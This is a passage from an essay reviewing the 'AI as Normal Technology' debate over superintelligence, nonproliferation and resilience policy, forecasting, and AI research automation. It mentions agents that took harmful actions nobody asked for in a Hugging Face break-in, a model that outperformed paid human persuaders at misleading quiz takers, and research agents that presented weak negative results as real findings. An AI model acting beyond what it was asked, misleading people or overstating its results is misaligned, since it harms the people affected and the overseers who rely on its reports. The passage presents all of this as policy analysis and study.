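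Narayanan and Kapoor's broader strategy is resilience. It includes preparations that make a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, less likely to cause harm and that limit any harm it does cause. They divide these measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation |
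| Defences that help whatever AI becomes | Early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, incentives for defenders to use AI |
| Measures suited to a normal technology | Competition, including the release of open-weight models; wide access to AI for defence; several regulators instead of one |

They describe the first three groups as "no regret" policies and hope that people on both sides of the debate will support them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) provides some evidence that this is possible. Gruetzemacher considers loss of control an urgent concern but objects that existing work focuses almost exclusively on alignment and prevention. For cases in which people could never regain control, the paper calls for immediate investment in resilience to reduce what an AI could attack.

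The two sides disagree about the fourth group. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open-weight releases, more competition, wide access and multiple regulators could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still cautiously recommend these measures, and say that governments should be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. A government can change the number of regulators, but changing course works poorly for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

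### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They include export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight releases. If superintelligence is coming, these policies are appealing because a government can watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce restrictions on building capable AI models. The knowledge needed to build them is already widespread, the cost keeps falling, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. Governments would need ever harsher measures to keep the restrictions working.

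Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation would make society more fragile. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, one flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relied on keeping models secret would be badly prepared if someone leaked one. If only a few companies built frontier models, only their employees would have the access that deep safety research requires. They also argue that this way of thinking can create the danger it aims to prevent. For example, developers may give a model more personal data and autonomy to help it make better safety decisions, but this also gives it more power.

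Part of this case has weakened since April 2025. In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that restricting AI's hacking abilities would be counterproductive unless the balance between attack and defence changed, because tools for finding software flaws tended to help defenders more. In September 2026, they wrote that advances in agents could plausibly upset that balance and that this possibility called for urgent action. They proposed ways to help defenders.

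### Derek Thompson's objection

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of their economic case. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), he praises the original essay and notes that economic growth is average and that even jobs that seemed vulnerable, such as radiology, are still growing. But he considers AI abnormal when it comes to safety. He writes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. AI models can develop dangerous abilities that their developers didn't expect, and Thompson argues that this justifies extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

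Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson had not defined "extraordinary", so they proposed three criteria:

- The measure is precautionary, restricting an activity before anyone has shown that it causes harm.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals might misuse.
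- It bypasses normal government, for instance through emergency declarations or executive orders.

A measure need not meet all three, but the more it meets, the stronger the justification it needs.

By this standard they accept some intervention. They place voluntary testing before release low on the scale and say it could give defenders more time to prepare if done well. They call export controls on advanced chips modest because countries routinely restrict sensitive exports. This is milder than their 2025 essay, which listed hardware export controls among its examples of nonproliferation. They still think chip controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, since publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

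Narayanan and Kapoor object to going much further. Nuclear nonproliferation required treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it worked as well as it did because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent material for AI. Chips are physical too, but once a company has trained an open-weight model, its capabilities can spread without another training run. They therefore expect real enforcement to require control over which models and research people may publish. They recall that the US government tried to restrict encryption software and put a programmer under criminal investigation. Courts and officials eventually rolled back those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

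Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the way society dealt with computer worms and automated tools for finding software flaws. Companies paid people to report vulnerabilities, improved their software and used the same tools as the attackers. They acknowledge that this was painful and that teenagers could take down major websites for a time. They now want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies that cannot defend themselves.

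The reply is convincing about the drawbacks of permanent controls, but it only partly answers Thompson. Defenders learned to stop worms after seeing them, whereas Thompson is worried about dangers that nobody has identified, and Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to identify specific risks and build defences against each. Early warning and general preparedness would help with an unknown danger, though less than a defence designed for it. A few months' delay could also be more useful than they suggest if defenders use it well.

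### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are a harder case because a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk is real and that AI may make some information easier to obtain. But they point out that an attacker would also need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can target these requirements now by screening synthetic biology orders better, tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. AI could help assess which new compounds are most dangerous. These measures would work whether or not an attacker used AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor say bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk.

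This is a good argument for screening, which would be worth having under any view of AI, but a weaker one against also restricting what models will help with. The history of cybersecurity is less reassuring here because software companies could learn from many damaging but survivable attacks. If AI also reduces the practical skill an attacker needs, defense will depend more on controlling materials and equipment, and those controls have to be in place before the first attack.

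Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the US government is ready to provide resilience. It requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which they consider the federal government poor at. When they wrote in May 2026, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on policies that both sides support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research. They warn that governments that do not invest in resilience may be forced into the extraordinary measures that Thompson favours, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be more burdensome and less effective.

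## Their critics, and how the disputed predictions are faring

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known opponents belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) twelve days before their essay came out. *AI 2027* predicted that superhuman AI would have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. In its scenario, companies use AI to speed up AI research and go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, although its members' median estimates were somewhat later.

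### The case for an abnormal technology

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group expects recursive self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce models so capable that arguments from the limits of present AI no longer apply. Such models could also help remove obstacles outside the lab, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. If that is right, the history of electricity is a poor guide to AI, because generators could not improve their own design.

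The group also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the wrong adopters. In its scenario, AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most. AI companies face little regulation and can use a new model as soon as it is built, so slow adoption elsewhere would hardly delay AI self-improvement. Even in medicine, where hospitals are slow to buy prediction tools, many doctors have started using AI without waiting for their employers. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

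The AI Futures Project responds to the example of slow progress on self-driving cars by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It attributes the delay to AI needing far more data than a person does, and future AI may need less. It also does not accept that gradual progress must be slow. In its own model, progress becomes very fast without any sudden jump.

The group agrees that monitoring and access limits are useful while AI is close to human level, but compares relying on them against a superintelligence to using ordinary cybersecurity against a foreign intelligence service. It considers alignment as important for AI as the loyalty of its own agents is for a spy agency. The group also rejects the distinction between speculative and other risks. Narayanan and Kapoor say nuclear war is not a speculative risk, but the middle half of forecasts on Metaculus for a nuclear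 war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%.

The point about AI companies is the hardest for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer, because their evidence on factories and working hours concerns customers, not developers. The example of doctors is weaker, because asking a chatbot for a second opinion requires no change in how a hospital works, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect those changes to be the slow part. Even if AI could learn from less data, patients in a clinical trial would not respond any sooner. The group's case therefore depends heavily on self-improvement leading to abilities that are useful far beyond AI research.

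### Where the two teams agree

In July 2025, members of the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams attended a workshop to find strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. That November they published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), with eleven points of agreement. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

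Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, which is a clearer test of the thesis than the original essay gave. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Both teams thought AI might soon beat experts on most existing benchmarks and still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. The teams also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that rapid self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

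The two teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, and that strong AGI would probably not have arrived. Three AI Futures Project members gave median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Both of the teams' expectations came into question within a year.

### Objections to the word "normal"

Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, thinks the word "normal" concedes too much to the industry. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) asks what changed between a book that called some AI snake oil and an essay that called AI normal, and suggests that society may have grown used to the fraud. She also argues that the word makes AI look like the next step in an inevitable march of progress. Against this view, she draws on the historian David Noble, who showed how corporate and military interests shaped industrial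 automation in post-war America.

Watters concedes that this reading may be ungenerous, and part of it is mistaken. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that "normal" means mundane, and they insist that people can shape what AI does. But their advice is mostly about how to adopt AI well, and they say much less about who should be able to refuse it.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi find both camps too narrow. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that large language models are best compared with markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganise relations among people. A chatbot connects its user to the many people who wrote its training text, although the user seems to be dealing only with a machine. Farrell and Shalizi see AI as another stage in an industrial revolution that began two centuries ago and was always stranger and messier than science fiction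 about superintelligence.

Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change and adds that new technologies spread slowly partly because people fight over which changes should happen and who should benefit. Farrell complains that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about AI's social consequences. The comparison of large models with markets also has a weakness. Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see the models as self-motivated agents in the making, but the break-in at Hugging Face showed that companies can already set models to work as agents that take harmful actions nobody asked for.

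### Four kinds of progress

In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan gave his fullest answer to those who expect self-improvement to change everything. He said people treat four kinds of progress as one because all of them used to be far away, much as explorers might use one name for a distant group of islands. He argued that none of the four implies any of the others.

| Kind of progress | What it would mean | What could hold it back |
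|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI builds better AI | It may improve only what a computer can measure, such as speed |
| Humanlike AI | AI matches people across a range of mental abilities, including creativity | Nobody has a clear test of creativity |
| Economically transformative AI | AI can do a wide range of valuable work | Reliability, unwritten expert knowledge, regulation, links to existing systems |
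| Superintelligence | AI far exceeds human abilities | Slow experiments, inherently unpredictable events, people who also use AI |

Narayanan pointed out that "self-improvement" could describe very different achievements. At one extreme, a model generates possible changes to its design and a program keeps those that work. He called this "glorified hyperparameter search", the automated tuning that engineers have done for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. He thinks today's models are capable enough to transform the economy eventually, but that the remaining obstacles will take a couple of decades to clear, regardless of progress in the lab.

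The distinctions are useful, but each of the four kinds of progress can still make the others more likely, even if it doesn't imply them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this to some extent. In a 2025 passage quoted in the joint statement in Asterisk, they wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved recursive self-improvement.

When Kapoor and colleagues announced STABL in November 2026, they published a chart that sorts the debate along two axes. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis how seriously they take the obstacles between AI's capabilities and its effects. At the top left are those who expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles, including many heads of AI companies and some of their strongest critics. At the bottom right are those who treat existing professions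 and institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. STABL, which takes both the potential and the obstacles seriously, belongs at the top right.

The chart reflects a change in emphasis since 2025. "AI as Normal Technology" argued mainly against expecting superintelligence, and said the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's impact. Now the first item on STABL's research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who defend the status quo for its own sake, and treat obstacles as something to study and sometimes remove. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they want to know whether trials could safely be faster.

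The chart is less fair to their opponents. Kapoor and colleagues say the top-left view often ignores organisational and regulatory obstacles, but the AI Futures Project discussed these obstacles at length and explained why it expects AI to overcome them.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Most of the argument concerns events years away, but the April 2025 essay also contains two predictions that people can test now. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans working in teams with simple automated tools. Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned that chance plays such a large part in these events that good forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

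The AI Futures Project granted that forecasting was a well-chosen example, but saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level. It argued that people in 1980 might have put the limit at the level of professional pundits. Researchers later identified "superforecasters", who did better than the pundits, and then found that teams and better ways of combining forecasts could improve on individuals.

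AI systems took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). A separate Metaculus comparison is closer to the wording of the prediction. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

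Neither result refutes the prediction. Winning an open contest doesn't show that bots can beat a trained team, and in Wilson's team comparison the bots caught up with the humans but didn't pass them. If human teams are near the limit, the bots' scores should level off close to theirs. Two near-ties in a row are consistent with that, but also with a steady rise that has just reached the human level. A clear lead for the bots over several seasons would count against both the prediction and the reasoning behind it.

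Narayanan now describes the contest as between people who use AI and AI acting alone, whereas the 2025 version allowed the humans only simple tools. The new version would make the prediction much harder to refute, because a team could start from a bot's forecast and change it only where it saw a mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, but the evidence on this is less favourable to them. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, ran an online quiz that paid people for correct answers. Either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The model was more successful at both, and people it misled earned less. However, the human persuaders were not trained professionals, and losing a small quiz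 bonus is much less serious than giving up one's savings or a password.

Narayanan and Kapoor noted in September 2025 that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. That is reassuring about how people had used AI by then, but it is weak evidence about how persuasive a model could be if someone made a serious attempt.

### Two papers and two rejections

Forecasts of rapid self-improvement usually assume that AI will be able to do AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption as part of CRUX, a project in which Narayanan also takes part. They gave an AI agent the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, so it could not look up the answer. They then asked the paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, to grade the agent's work as they would a conference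 submission.

The study used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each, an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, extra computing power for experiments and web access. The authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the original authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small datasets, some of them artificial, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their credits unspent. AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, which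 was not their worst mark. This suggests that poor judgement was a bigger problem than a shortage of ideas.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Still, two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have come out since. Some of the faults, such as exceeding the page limit or leaving money unspent, may also be easy for developers to fix.

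The study also tests a demanding form of automation, in which researchers hand over a whole project and wait for the result. AI could speed up research a lot while people still choose the direction and decide when a result is good enough.

### METR's evidence

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found signs of such a speed-up inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR said much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

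This changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts considerably. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of their scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario had placed five months later. They now expect 2027 to bring an AI that a company would choose over all its human researchers, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

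Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to that last step because METR measured progress towards automating AI research, and people with longer forecasts already doubted that such automation would produce expert ability in other fields. This is close to Narayanan's distinction between self-improvement and other kinds of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor still face a difficulty, since they predicted in their essay that automation would play a gradually increasing role in AI development, and doubling the pace within about a year would be fast for a gradual change.

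METR's tests of publicly available models had more mixed results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. On METR's tasks, which are largely about software, the length of task that models could complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models were also improving at tasks that are hard to score, but they did worse where the work required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the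 open-ended tests and said the results did not surprise him.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On the same day as METR's update, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

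Kapoor and colleagues had written on 10 November of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. This gap explains much of the contrast between the Riemann proof and the CRUX papers. When a computer can recognise a correct answer, developers can train a model on such problems, and an agent can try thousands of approaches and discard those that fail. But no program can check whether an agent's dataset is too small to support its conclusion, or whether the question has stopped being interesting.

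The explanation works less well for creativity. In July, Narayanan called creativity the clearest case of an uncheckable task and said language models seemed nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. He allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas, such as the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the Riemann hypothesis was one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A computer can check a proof even when finding it requires new ideas, so a checkable goal may be enough to get creative work from a model. The proof also casts doubt on the joint expectation that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029, although Claude had guidance from Alpöge.

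Narayanan had illustrated his point about creativity with a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By November, Patel had shortened his forecast for superintelligence, which earlier in the year he would have put at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

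Patel's inference holds only as far as AI research resembles mathematics. Part of it does, because a program can measure whether a model has become faster or more efficient, and Narayanan accepts that self-improvement could bring large gains in those areas. Choosing what to study and judging whether the evidence is good enough are less like proving a theorem, and the CRUX agents failed at both. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. If graders began to accept the agents' papers, that would be direct evidence that agents are improving at these tasks.
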